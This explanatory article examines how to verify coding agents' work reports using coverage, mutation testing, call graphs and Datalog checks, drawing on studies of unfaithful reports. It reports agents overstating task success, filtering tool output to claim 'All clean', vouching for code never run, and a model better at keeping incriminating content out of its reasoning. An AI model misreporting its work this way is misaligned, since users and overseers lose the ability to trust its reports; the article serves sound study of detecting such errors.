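# Checking a coding agent's claims about its own code with mutation testing, branch coverage and call graphs

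## What does it mean to check a coding agent's claim with a tool?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work on its own. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands, and stops when the model marks the task as done. The user then gets a work report, which is the agent's account of what it did and what it established. A claim is any checkable statement in the report, such as that the bug is gone, that the tests cover every case, or that nothing else used the function the agent deleted. Programmers had tools for examining such statements long before coding agents existed. Coverage tools record which parts of a program the tests run. Mutation testing plants small mistakes in the code and counts how many of them make a test fail. Call-graph analysis maps which functions can call which others. Checking a claim with a tool means running one of these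 programs on the code the agent delivered and comparing the result with the claim.

### What the agent does and what it hands back

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how far coding agents have spread on GitHub, defines a coding agent as a language model "running in a loop with tool access" and working towards a goal. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) presents Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose main loop is 18 lines of Python. In each round, Ark sends the model the task, a page of standing instructions and a record of the steps so far, because the model retains nothing between calls. The model outputs one action: list the files, read one, search for some text, run the tests, or finish. Ark carries out the action, adds the output to the record and starts the next round. Unless Ark reaches its limit on rounds first, the loop ends when the model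 outputs the finish action, so the same model that did the work also determines when it is complete.

Ark returns only a patch, a list of line-by-line changes, and Valente's standing instructions forbid the model to claim that anyone has applied it. Commercial agents return more prose. OpenAI's announcement of its agent, *Introducing Codex* (2025), reproduces the agent's instructions, which ask for a final response that cites files in its summary and terminal output in its testing section. OpenAI still called it essential that users review the code themselves. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works in a temporary environment, runs tests there, and can open a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), an agent that determines that it is finished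 may summarise its changes in the pull request. Reviewers rely on that text to understand the intent and scope of the change, and *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) raises the concern that agents write it without human oversight and may mislead at scale.

A coding agent's report matters because people read it instead of watching the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers hand over a task, come back to a report and use it to decide what to inspect or accept. An agent that resumes the job in a later session depends on the same kind of report. Yang, He and colleagues call a report unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict a claim in it or fail to support one. They found at least one such claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they sampled.

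In one of their cases, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables, and wrote that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program used them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine discarded every database command that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had added the calls, but it had never established that the tables would exist.

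Sometimes the evidence behind a claim comes from a different version of the code. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program for repairing code produced the required output on both development cases, but it had never run the exact version it delivered.

### An example: the shipping fee

A much smaller case is enough to show what the tools do. Suppose that a shop asks a coding agent for a function that works out the delivery charge on an order. The agent writes this:

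```python
def shipping_fee(total, member):
    fee = 5
    if total >= 50:
        fee = 0
    if member and fee > 0:
        fee = fee - 2
    return fee
```

Here `total` is the value of the order, and `member` is true if the shopper belongs to the shop's membership scheme. The fee starts at 5. It drops to 0 for orders of 50 or more, and members get 2 off any fee that remains. The agent also writes two tests:

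```python
assert shipping_fee(60, False) is not None
assert shipping_fee(20, True) == 3
```

Its work report makes four claims, in which "the customer" is the shop that ordered the function:

1. Every branch is tested.
2. The tests would catch a mistake in the rules.
3. The old function `legacy_fee` was unused, and I have removed it.
4. The fee is what the customer asked for.

A test is code that runs part of a program on chosen inputs and checks the output. The check is called an assertion, a condition that must hold for the test to pass. In the first test, the condition is only that the function returns something other than `None`, Python's marker for the absence of a value. In the second, it is that the fee equals 3. An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. It can be an assertion, a written specification, an earlier version of the program, or a person who knows the right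 answer.

Static analysis examines code without running it, as a reader does when counting the `if` lines in `shipping_fee`. Dynamic analysis observes code while it runs on particular inputs, for instance by calling the function with 60 and `False` and recording which lines execute.

A branch is one outcome of a decision in the program. For example, `if total >= 50` has two branches, one for orders of 50 or more and one for smaller orders. Branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests exercise. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change, such as `total > 50` in place of `total >= 50`. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and the mutant survives if they all pass. A call graph shows which functions can call which others. For the shop's code before the agent's edit, it would have an arrow to `legacy_fee` from every function that the analysis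 found could call it.

### Why not ask another model?

The quickest way to check the shop's report would be to give it to a second language model and ask whether it is true. Yang and colleagues tested a similar method on 2,356 claims from real reports. They gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the record of the agent's work and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The model caught 59.71% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. The researchers then had the same model pick out each claim and compare it with the records, using a list of known kinds of error. With this guided procedure, it caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of its flags were correct.

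That is a good result for the guided procedure, though it is measured against the annotators' own judgement, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. It is also a reason to be cautious about a model's opinions, because the share of problems the model found changed by 27 percentage points with the procedure, even though the model, reports and records were the same.

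Earlier work found the same instability in judgements of code. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), models judged whether small programs met their requirements, without running any tests. GPT-4o scored 52.4% on one set of problems with a plain prompt and 85.4% with a prompt that had it compare behaviours. On another set, a prompt that asked for reflection in two phases lowered its score from 63.7% to 48.3%. GPT-4o is an old model, so those figures don't show how well current models perform, but the dependence on wording seems to have persisted, given what happened with GPT-6 Astra. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the literature on model judges of code, whose verdicts shift with the model, the task format and the prompt design. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that a model which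 reasons without running the code may reject a correct program or accept a faulty one. A judge that reads the report may also respond to its tone. Yang and colleagues cite research in which model judges relied on confident closing language as a sign of success.

A coverage tool, by contrast, runs the two shipping tests and counts the branches that execute. If the program behaves the same way each time, anyone who repeats the run with the same code, tests and settings gets the same count, however confidently the agent phrased its report. Tests that depend on the clock or on a network connection may give different counts. A measurement can also supply evidence that the agent never collected, whereas a model that only rereads the records is limited to what they contain, and a claim may be true even if the records don't support it.

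A coverage tool measures only one exact thing, and somebody has to decide whether the claim was about that thing. A second model, by contrast, will give an opinion on any of the four shipping claims, including the last. One agent in Yang and colleagues' sample claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the user had to press a "Load more" button to see further entries. The guided model caught the difference by reading the code. A count of branches would not have shown it, since the button may work and be well tested.

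Running tests by machine makes the result repeatable, but the result can still be wrong if the tests are too weak to catch a fault. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared models' verdicts on code with the outcomes of a benchmark's tests, and counted each disagreement as the model's error. In a few of those cases, the model had correctly rejected faulty code that passed the tests.

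### One counterexample is enough

To refute a claim is to show by a tool's result that it is false. Many claims in work reports are universal, such as that every branch is tested, that the tests would catch any mistake, or that no use of a function remains. A single exception refutes a universal claim. If an agent writes that all cases are tested and a tool finds one that no test exercises, the claim is false, even if four hundred tests pass. Passing tests do much less to show that the claim is true, because each one shows only that the program gave an acceptable answer on one input.

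Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) contains the classic statement that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> (about 18 quadrillion) possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to look at the mechanism's structure rather than treat it as a black box.

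The slogan is a little too strong, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, because if the set of inputs is small enough, trying them all proves the function correct on that set. `shipping_fee` comes close to being such a case. If orders are whole numbers from 0 to 10,000 and a shopper either is or is not a member, there are 20,002 possible calls, and a computer could make them all in well under a second. But someone would still need to know the right fee for each call, and copying it from the function's own output would prove nothing. More generally, the essay argues that one never proves a program correct, only that it conforms to a specification, which may be wrong or incomplete.

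The list of branches is also finite, so a coverage tool can check whether each one ran during the tests. The tool can't determine whether "tested" in the agent's first claim means only "ran".

Each of the four shipping claims would be disproved by a different kind of counterexample. A branch that neither test runs would disprove the first, and a mistake in the fee rules that leaves both tests passing would disprove the second. A call to `legacy_fee` from somewhere else in the shop's code would disprove the third. The fourth would be disproved by even one order for which the function charges something other than what the shop asked for, but you would have to know what the shop asked for to recognise that order.

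A supposed counterexample can be wrong. Static analysis has to allow for runs that nobody has observed, so it may report a call that never happens. The newsletter essay describes the same problem with proof tools, which can warn of an error that cannot occur. A failing test is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the program and the assertion disagree, and the program may be right if the test contains the wrong expected value. The result must also come from the version of the code that the claim is about. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy" in production, but the health check had passed on the previous version and the new one had not yet started.

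## How often are coding agents' reports wrong, and in what ways?

Yang and colleagues took their figure of 37.24% from a random sample of reports. They also collected 339 claims that developers had disputed and sorted them by kind of error, but this second set can't be used to estimate how often reports are wrong.

### Complaints and random samples

Both sets come from SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent session logs that developers agreed to publish. The disputed claims are ones that developers had complained about. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, including SWE-chat's, for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They kept 16,118 episodes and classed 22.58% of them as inaccurate self-reporting, in which the agent misreports the status of its own work. Yang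 and colleagues started from 1,221 annotations in that class and kept 395 claims about the work that the user had challenged and for which the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. They classified 339 of these claims. For the other 56, the records didn't settle what had gone wrong.

This set contains only claims that an agent took back, so it doesn't measure how often claims are wrong. It leaves out the reports that were right, the errors that nobody noticed and the errors that a developer quietly fixed. Tang and colleagues' 22.58% is similarly limited because it is a share of complaints. If agents improved at everything except reporting, that share would rise even though the reports were no worse. Something like this may have happened between February 2025 and April 2026, when complaints per user message fell but the share about inaccurate self-reporting rose. The rise was not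 statistically significant within code-editor sessions or within command-line sessions, so part of it may reflect a shift towards the command line, where the share is higher (26.66%, against 20.36% in code editors).

To estimate how often reports are wrong, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that were out of scope or that they couldn't classify, which left 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the result. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) had at least one unfaithful claim. Of those, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

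The rate per claim is lower, at roughly one in five. The researchers later tested a detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports, and the percentages they published imply that about 484 of the claims were unfaithful. The errors seem to be concentrated in some of the reports. The reports averaged nearly six claims each, so errors spread at random would probably have affected more than 162 reports.

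Yang and colleagues call their result a description of the sampled reports, "not a corpus-wide prevalence estimate". The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters working in public repositories, so the rate may be different for company code. The researchers also counted claims they couldn't resolve as if nothing were wrong with them, which lowers the rate. The figure is good evidence that unfaithful claims are common, but it shouldn't be used as the rate for a particular agent or company.

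### What the wrong claims look like

Two researchers sorted the 339 disputed claims independently. Their average agreement was 0.757 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The result has four categories and eleven subtypes:

| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes (number of claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Completeness (110); behaviour under stated conditions (71); a partial result taken as proof that something works (56) |
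| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Outcomes of checks (21); history of actions (13); quantities (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes (25); incorrect rules (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong object (13); wrong version (12); wrong source (3) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

Some of the agents that overstated their success had done real work. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user wanted to update had not changed. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Claims about when code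 runs can be wrong in only some cases, for example when an early exit skips a filter that the agent said would always apply.

False claims that work is finished may make up a smaller share of all wrong claims than of disputed ones, because developers soon notice when a feature doesn't work. A wrong explanation of why a bug occurred can go unchallenged if the bug is gone.

Some of the clearest examples come from the smaller categories. In one session, an agent created four files, each describing a pending task, and reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14. The directory held ten files, the original six and the four new ones. When the user asked how the number had jumped, the agent recounted and corrected it. The files were fine, and a one-line command that counts files would have caught the error.

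In another session, the agent ran the right tool, Biome, which checks code for formatting mistakes and other problems, but it kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The result was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." The line showed only that Biome had run and changed nothing. Biome can print the same line alongside a list of problems, and a later check found a formatting error. Anyone who verifies this kind of claim needs the tool's full output, because the agent's excerpt may omit the problems Biome found.

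The agent that reported production "deployed and healthy" made a different mistake, which was to rely on a health check of the wrong version. It had just pushed a fix, and the deployment system did return a healthy result, but the result was for an older commit (a saved version of the code). Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started. Running the health check again would not have exposed the error, because the check was accurate for the version it covered. Someone had to compare the commit in the result with the commit that contained the fix.

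In the cases that Yang and colleagues could trace, sorting out such an error took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of the agent responding and running tools (median 5.57). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The wrong report may not be what annoyed them, since in many of these cases the software was also broken.

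### A detector that reads the records

The guided procedure that did better than a plain prompt is a program called FaithDetector. Yang and colleagues took its list of known errors from the classification above. For each claim, the program gives a verdict, the evidence and a reason. They withheld everything that happened after the report, so the model's input did not show whether the user had objected.

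They compared FaithDetector with the plain prompt using macro-F1. Precision, P, is the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful, and recall, R, is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flags. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either of them is low. FaithDetector's precision of 90.93% and recall of 86.98% give an F1 of 88.91% on unfaithful claims. The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.21%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 93.06%, so both kinds of claim count equally even though far more claims are faithful. The plain prompt, with a recall of 59.71% on unfaithful claims, had a macro-F1 of 80.42%.

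The published percentages imply that FaithDetector missed 63 of about 484 unfaithful claims, while the plain prompt missed 195. FaithDetector also raised fewer false alarms, 42 against 78. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the list of errors and how much from going through the report claim by claim.

One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned an agent's claim that `npm install`, a command that downloads the packages a project depends on, had generated a file called `package-lock.json`. The records showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command had succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never confirmed that the file was there. FaithDetector only reads records and runs no new analysis, so it could not list the directory to settle the matter.

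### Wrong reports and failed work

An agent's failure rate is a poor measure of how often its reports are wrong, because it can report a failure accurately or misdescribe work it completed, as with the four files. *AgentSWE* measured both failures and wrong reports. Its coding agents built or improved other agents while testing them on a few visible cases, and the researchers then scored the finished agents on hidden cases. Most of the work was poor. The 50 attempts to build an agent from nothing averaged 11.2 points out of 100, and 20 of them scored zero.

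The researchers also compared each final report with the coding agent's recorded actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. They counted a report as wrong only if this evidence contradicted it. An accurate report of success on the visible cases did not count as wrong if the program later failed on the hidden ones. By this standard, 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents were wrong, as were 3 of 19 reports on improved ones.

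All nine wrong reports claimed completion. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of them. This suggests checking claims of success first, though the numbers are small. Even if one in ten such admissions were wrong, a sample of 21 would contain no wrong ones about 11% of the time. The rate of 9 in 61 can't be compared with 37.24%, because Yang and colleagues counted claims that the records merely failed to support.

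In four of the six wrong reports on newly built agents, the coding agent vouched for code whose final version had never run. In another, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with every citation resolving, although one round earlier the judge had scored both visible cases 5 and reported that no citations matched. The delivered agents also made false reports. In a third group of tasks, where coding agents added features to existing agents, 13 of the 33 delivered versions reported outcomes that their own logs or files contradicted.

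In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls a run a "false success" when the agent claims completion but the system's state shows otherwise, and an "honest failure" when the agent acknowledges that it couldn't do the task. Advani examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program checks whether the database ended up as it should. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 35.6% were false successes, 43.5% were honest failures, and the rest were ambiguous. The share of false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

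These figures are shares of failed runs. False successes make up about 6% of all 9,876 runs. On AppWorld, a test in which coding agents operate simulated personal apps, false successes made up 75.8% of failed runs, but the models tested were GPT-4o and others of its generation or older. That figure covers only agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure, and only runs in which the agent recorded a status.

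Advani had five models judge the tau2-bench runs. Even with the full task specification, no model scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FaithDetector's much better result is compatible with this, because Advani's judges were older models and had to determine whether a whole task had succeeded, while FaithDetector only had to determine whether the records supported a particular claim.

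OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for "higher-severity misaligned behavior" as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison covers misconduct in general, so it can't be converted into a rate of false success claims.

### Mistakes and lies

None of these studies measures how often agents lie. A lie requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, and a log of commands and outputs doesn't record beliefs. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the records don't support it, regardless of what the agent believed.

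Some of the errors seem unlikely to be deliberate. The agent that counted 14 tasks had the correct list in its own records and nothing obvious to gain from the wrong count. In one of the nine wrong *AgentSWE* reports, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made its work look worse by writing that two test tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although one of them had scored 36 and 22. The same report also made the work look better by leaving out four tasks on which the delivered version had got worse. The Biome case is harder to judge. Filtering the output removed the part where problems would have appeared, but "No fixes applied" also sounds like good news to anyone who doesn't know the tool.

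Tang and colleagues hypothesize that training may also contribute to inaccurate reports by rewarding correct code and answers that sound finished, because honest reporting is harder to measure. Their logs often don't show why a report was wrong, and 48.17% of the causes they assigned to inaccurate self-reports were "cannot determine".

Advani found that when Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview falsely reported success, it tended to argue in its written reasoning that the requested action should have worked, then assert that it had, without checking. This looks more like unearned confidence than concealment, but written reasoning is not a dependable record of intent and may be getting less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there.

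Checking the code doesn't require knowing whether the agent lied or made a mistake. If one branch of `shipping_fee` never runs during the tests, the claim that every branch is tested is false either way.

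## How is a sentence in a report turned into something a tool can check?

The shop's agent wrote, "The old function `legacy_fee` was unused, and I have removed it." A call-graph tool takes a version of the code and the name of a function, and outputs the callers it finds. To check the agent's sentence, a person or a program has to work out those inputs from it, decide which output would make it false, and compare that with the tool's actual output. A mistake in translating the sentence can lead to a wrong verdict even if the tool works perfectly.

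### Splitting the report into claims

The sentence about `legacy_fee` contains two claims, that nothing called the function before the agent's edit and that the function is absent from the delivered code. Either can be true without the other. A text search of the delivered files can show whether the function is gone, but it won't find callers that the agent deleted along with it.

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) say a claim should be the smallest self-contained statement that can be judged true or false, with its subject, conditions and scope intact. They had GPT-5.6 Luna extract such claims from the written reasoning of four coding models during 400 attempts at repository tasks. Luna also had to quote the words each claim came from, and the researchers checked that those words appeared in the reasoning. People then reviewed 2,149 of the extracted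 claims and accepted 93.3%. Another 2.9% were not checkable claims about the task, and 3.8% had the wrong type. The review covered only extracted claims, so it doesn't show how many Luna missed.

The reasoning contained 191 claims per attempt, too many to check by hand. Work reports contain about six claims each, so checking all of them is practical.

### Fixing the object, the version and the conditions

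A claim must identify exactly which code it refers to, and a name may not be enough. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. Two patches were meant to print years before 1000 with two digits, and one called `format()` on the year. A model treated this as Python's built-in function and classified the patches as equivalent. But the file defined its own `format()`, which expects a date rather than a number, so that patch would have crashed.

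The version a claim refers to matters as much as the object. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR", the pull request under discussion. The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the branch contained the fix but the merged code did not. A tool checking this claim would have to look for the fix's commit in the merged version, not just on the branch.

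The conditions a claim depends on are easier to overlook. Another agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to "see all HIGH+CRITICAL findings". But the web page explicitly requested 100 results each time, so the new default never applied to searches from the page. A direct call to the service without a limit would have made the claim look true. The user was going to search from the page, so the check had to start there.

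### "All", "some" and "none"

With the object, version and conditions settled, the claim can become a logical statement. "Every branch is tested" becomes:

∀b ∃t Runs(t, b)

This means that for every branch *b* there is some test *t* that runs it. The statement is false if:

∃b ∀t ¬Runs(t, b)

A tool can check the claim "every branch is run by some test" by looking for a counterexample. Negating the claim swaps "every" and "some", so the tool looks for some branch that every test fails to run.

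| Form | Example | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| All | Every branch is tested | One branch that no test runs |
| None | Nothing calls `legacy_fee` | One call to it |
| Some | At least one test uses an order of exactly 50 | A look through all the tests that finds no such order |

A "some" claim is harder to refute because no single observation is enough. The shop has only two tests, with orders of 60 and 20, so it is easy to check that neither uses 50. But if an agent claims that some input makes the old program crash, there may be infinitely many inputs to try, and a thousand runs without a crash would not refute the claim.

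Many claims imply these words without stating them. One agent in Wang and colleagues' study reasoned that a database module used a library "only for Lock", which means that no other function used it, but a second function did. Another agent claimed that all the entries in a browser's list of website workarounds used automatically generated names, but the entry for Google Docs set its own. Claims that were true in some cases but stated too broadly made up 24.7% of the faulty claims that the researchers confirmed by hand.

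Translation can also change which cases a claim covers. Suppose the shop's agent writes, "Members get 2 off any fee that remains." If the translation drops "any fee that remains", an order of 60 seems to refute the claim, because delivery is free and members and non-members both pay 0. But the agent's claim covers only orders that still have a delivery fee.

"All tests pass" is true even if the test program found no tests to run, because a statement about every member of an empty set is true. The check should also require that at least one test ran.

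### Choosing the observation

Writing down what result would refute the claim before running anything makes it harder to accept whatever the tool outputs as support. The instructions for a checking agent in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) warn against a "proxy", a weaker check that a wrong answer could also pass. The shop's `is not None` test is a proxy because it would pass even if the function charged 500. The instructions also tell the checking agent to work out the expected answer from the specification, because repeating the original agent's method may repeat its mistake.

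What counts as a counterexample depends on how a tool can err. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual distinction between "may" and "must" analyses. A may analysis includes everything the program could do, and possibly some things it can't. A must analysis includes only things the program can do, but may leave some out. If a may analysis reports a call to `legacy_fee`, the call is a candidate counterexample that still needs confirming. A call observed while the program runs is a real counterexample. If neither method finds a call, the may analysis is the better evidence that none exists, provided it includes everything the program could do.

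### Running the tool and recording how

Someone else should be able to repeat the check, so its record needs the commit, the tool's version and settings, the environment (such as the operating system and installed packages), the command and the full output.

The tool should run on what the agent delivered, which may differ from what the agent tested. Wang and colleagues describe an attempt in which Qwen3.6 added a file to its patch by writing the patch's text by hand. The header listed 77 lines, but there were 81, so applying the patch cut off the end of the file and the program no longer built. The complete file had compiled in the agent's environment. Applying the patch to a clean copy of the project would have exposed the problem.

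A tool's version and settings can change its output even if the code stays the same. *How Well Do SAST Tools Work Across Languages?* (2026), a comparison of tools that look for security flaws without running the code, cites research in which different versions of one tool gave significantly different results. *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews studies in which an analyser's settings affected its precision and performance. If two runs disagree, a record of the version and settings used for each shows whether the code or the tool changed.

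One run shows little if a test depends on timing or a network. A test that fails at random in one run out of ten has a 35% chance of passing ten times in a row (0.9<sup>10</sup>). The chance of seeing no failure drops below 5% only after 29 runs. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which they may not be if they share a slow machine or a broken connection.

A test failure does not necessarily disprove an agent's claim that its change broke nothing, because the test may have been failing intermittently before the change. Running the test the same number of times on the old version gives a basis for comparison.

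### Refuted, not refuted or unknown

A claim is refuted if the tool finds a counterexample that matches the claim's object, version and conditions, and not refuted if the planned search finishes without finding one. The result is unknown if the search can't finish or the tool can't make the necessary observation, for example because the program doesn't build or the check needs a password that nobody supplied. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* tells the checking agent to report such a claim as "unverified" with the reason, and never to assume that it holds. A later section explains why call-graph tools also need an "unknown" verdict.

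Wang and colleagues used similar verdicts but had a model assign them. An agent running GPT-5.6 Luna examined each of the 76,537 claims in a fresh copy of the original project, where it could read code and documentation and run tests. It judged 81.8% supported, 11.2% refuted and 7.1% unresolved. The researchers checked 896 of the refuted claims by hand and confirmed 773 (86.3%), so about one refutation in seven was wrong, even though the agent had to cite evidence for each. Those errors are a reason to let a deterministic tool produce the counterexample where possible.

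He and colleagues built a system called AGINT that grades evidence with ordinary code, not the model. An item starts as "open" and becomes "filled" when the model writes something about it. It becomes "cited" if the model refers to a file and line that exist, though nobody has checked that the model read the line correctly. Only an observation from a run AGINT carried out itself counts as "witnessed", so if the model writes that it reproduced a crash, the item stays at "cited" or below. AGINT also does not accept a final answer while a required item is open.

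AGINT reproduced the error in 293 of 475 places where a program might use a null pointer, one that points to nothing. An ordinary agent with a command line reproduced it in 253. The status of the 182 places where AGINT did not reproduce the error remains unknown.

### Translating an explanation into logic

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, automated much of this translation. Their agent reads code and explains its answer to a question about it. A model turns the explanation into facts in Datalog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules for deriving further facts. A Datalog engine called Soufflé then works out what follows. The researchers call the explanation correct if two conditions hold:

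1. CodeSemantics ⇒ AgentClaims
2. AgentClaims ⇒ VerificationCondition

The arrow means "implies". CodeSemantics is what the code does, AgentClaims is the set of facts taken from the explanation, and VerificationCondition is the property that the explanation is supposed to establish. If both conditions hold, the property is true of the code. The second condition alone shows only that the property follows from what the agent said.

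They illustrate the method with a five-line program that should pass only zeros to a function called `output`:

| Line | Code | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `int a = 0;` | `defZero("a", 1)` |
| 2 | `int d = 2;` | `defNonZero("d", 2)` |
| 3 | `output(d);` | `outputFn("d", 3)` |
| 4 | `int c = a;` | `copy("c", "a", 4)` |
| 5 | `output(c);` | `outputFn("c", 5)` |

One rule marks a variable as zero if it copies a variable that an earlier line set to zero. A matching rule covers non-zero values. Another rule marks the program as unsafe if `output` receives a variable that an earlier line set to a non-zero value.

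Soufflé can derive from lines 1 and 4 that `c` is zero, so line 5 is fine. Line 2 gives `d` a non-zero value and line 3 passes it to `output`, so the program is unsafe. Safety here is an "all" claim that every input to `output` is zero, and `d` is a counterexample. An agent that supplied these facts and still called the program safe would have contradicted itself.

Suppose the model mistranslates line 2 as `defZero("d", 2)`. Soufflé still applies every rule correctly, but to a false fact, so it can no longer derive that the program is unsafe, and the error goes unnoticed.

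Sistla and colleagues did not check the first condition, so they had no safeguard against this. They took the facts from the model without comparing them with the code. They suggest that a compiler or static analyser could supply facts about the code, but left that to future work.

### What the method caught

The first test of the method covered 20 bugs from internal Google projects. In each bug, a program used a variable before giving it a value. The agent explained each bug five times, and a person judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. To validate an explanation, Soufflé had to find an uninitialized variable, a path along which its value travelled, and a place where the program used that value.

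With one translation per explanation, it validated only 18 of the 88, usually because the model left out facts from the explanation. Combining the facts from five translations raised the number to 36, which covered 13 of the 20 bugs. A bug counted as covered if at least one of its five explanations passed, so 13 of 20 does not mean that the method works on 65% of explanations. A newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 27 of 88 with a single translation.

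Soufflé's other verdict here was "don't know", and it validated none of the explanations the person had rejected. But there were only 12 of those, and the task was unusually easy because a tool had already detected each bug during a run and recorded where it happened.

In the second experiment, the agent judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It was wrong on 8 of 20 pairs, and the method caught 6 of those errors. In one, the agent treated `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` as opposites because of their names. It did so again after the researchers showed it the definitions, in which one function reads a flag and the other tests whether a message has zero bytes. Soufflé caught the error because its rules treat functions with different names as different.

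The same caution made it reject three correct answers, including one about code that replaced a `switch` statement with an equivalent chain of `if` statements. It also missed two cases where the agent wrongly called the two versions of the code different. In one of them, the agent had never retrieved the definition of a function that appeared in only one version. Soufflé had no other source for the definition, so it reached the same wrong answer.

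Catching six of the eight errors is less impressive than it sounds. In all six, the agent had wrongly answered "equivalent", so a program that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught them too. That program would also have rejected all six of the agent's correct "equivalent" answers, whereas Soufflé accepted three of them. This is a small advantage on 20 hand-picked examples.

### When the translation is wrong

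Whether a missing fact does harm depends on the form of the claim. In the bug experiment, Soufflé had to find a complete path from the variable to its use, so a missing fact led to "don't know". In the five-line program, Soufflé had to find a violation. If the model omits the fact that `d` is non-zero, Soufflé finds no violation and the program looks safe. A system that searches for violations therefore has to establish that its facts are complete before it reports "not refuted".

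Combining several translations helps with missing facts, but it can also add false ones. Sistla and colleagues argue that the formal checks would catch any inconsistency. The checks may catch two facts that contradict each other, but an invented fact that contradicts nothing could complete a proof. Catching such a fact requires the first condition.

Checking that condition would be simple for the five-line program, because a parser could read the value of `d` from line 2, but it is much harder for a large project. Ugare and Chandra argue that a full formal treatment is impractical for code that spans many frameworks and languages. They instead had a model fill in a structured argument with premises, a trace of each test and any counterexample. The model's accuracy at predicting whether two patches would get the same test results rose from 78.2% to 88.8% on 170 difficult pairs. But the model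 still wrote the premises, and in about half of the 19 remaining errors it had missed a difference in how the patches ran.

Keeping the agent's original words next to the logical statement helps a person see whether the statement leaves out a condition. A person can do this for six claims in a report, but not for hundreds of Datalog facts.

### Small functions and whole projects

The more often models misread code, the more errors a check of the facts would find. Liu and Gao (2026) measured how often a model misreads code in a preliminary experiment in *Trusting the Tool*, before their main study of how models treat a tool's evidence. They asked a DeepSeek model to predict the output of 135 small Python programs, reasoning step by step. They translated the claims in its reasoning into a small formal language and checked 1,257 of them.

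Of these, 337 were static claims about the program's structure. None was wrong, so, as Liu and Gao point out, a program that checked them would have had nothing to correct. The other 920 were dynamic claims about a particular run, such as the value of a variable or the number of times a loop repeated. Of the dynamic claims, 3.0% were wrong on one set of programs and 0.4% on the other, or about ten errors in total.

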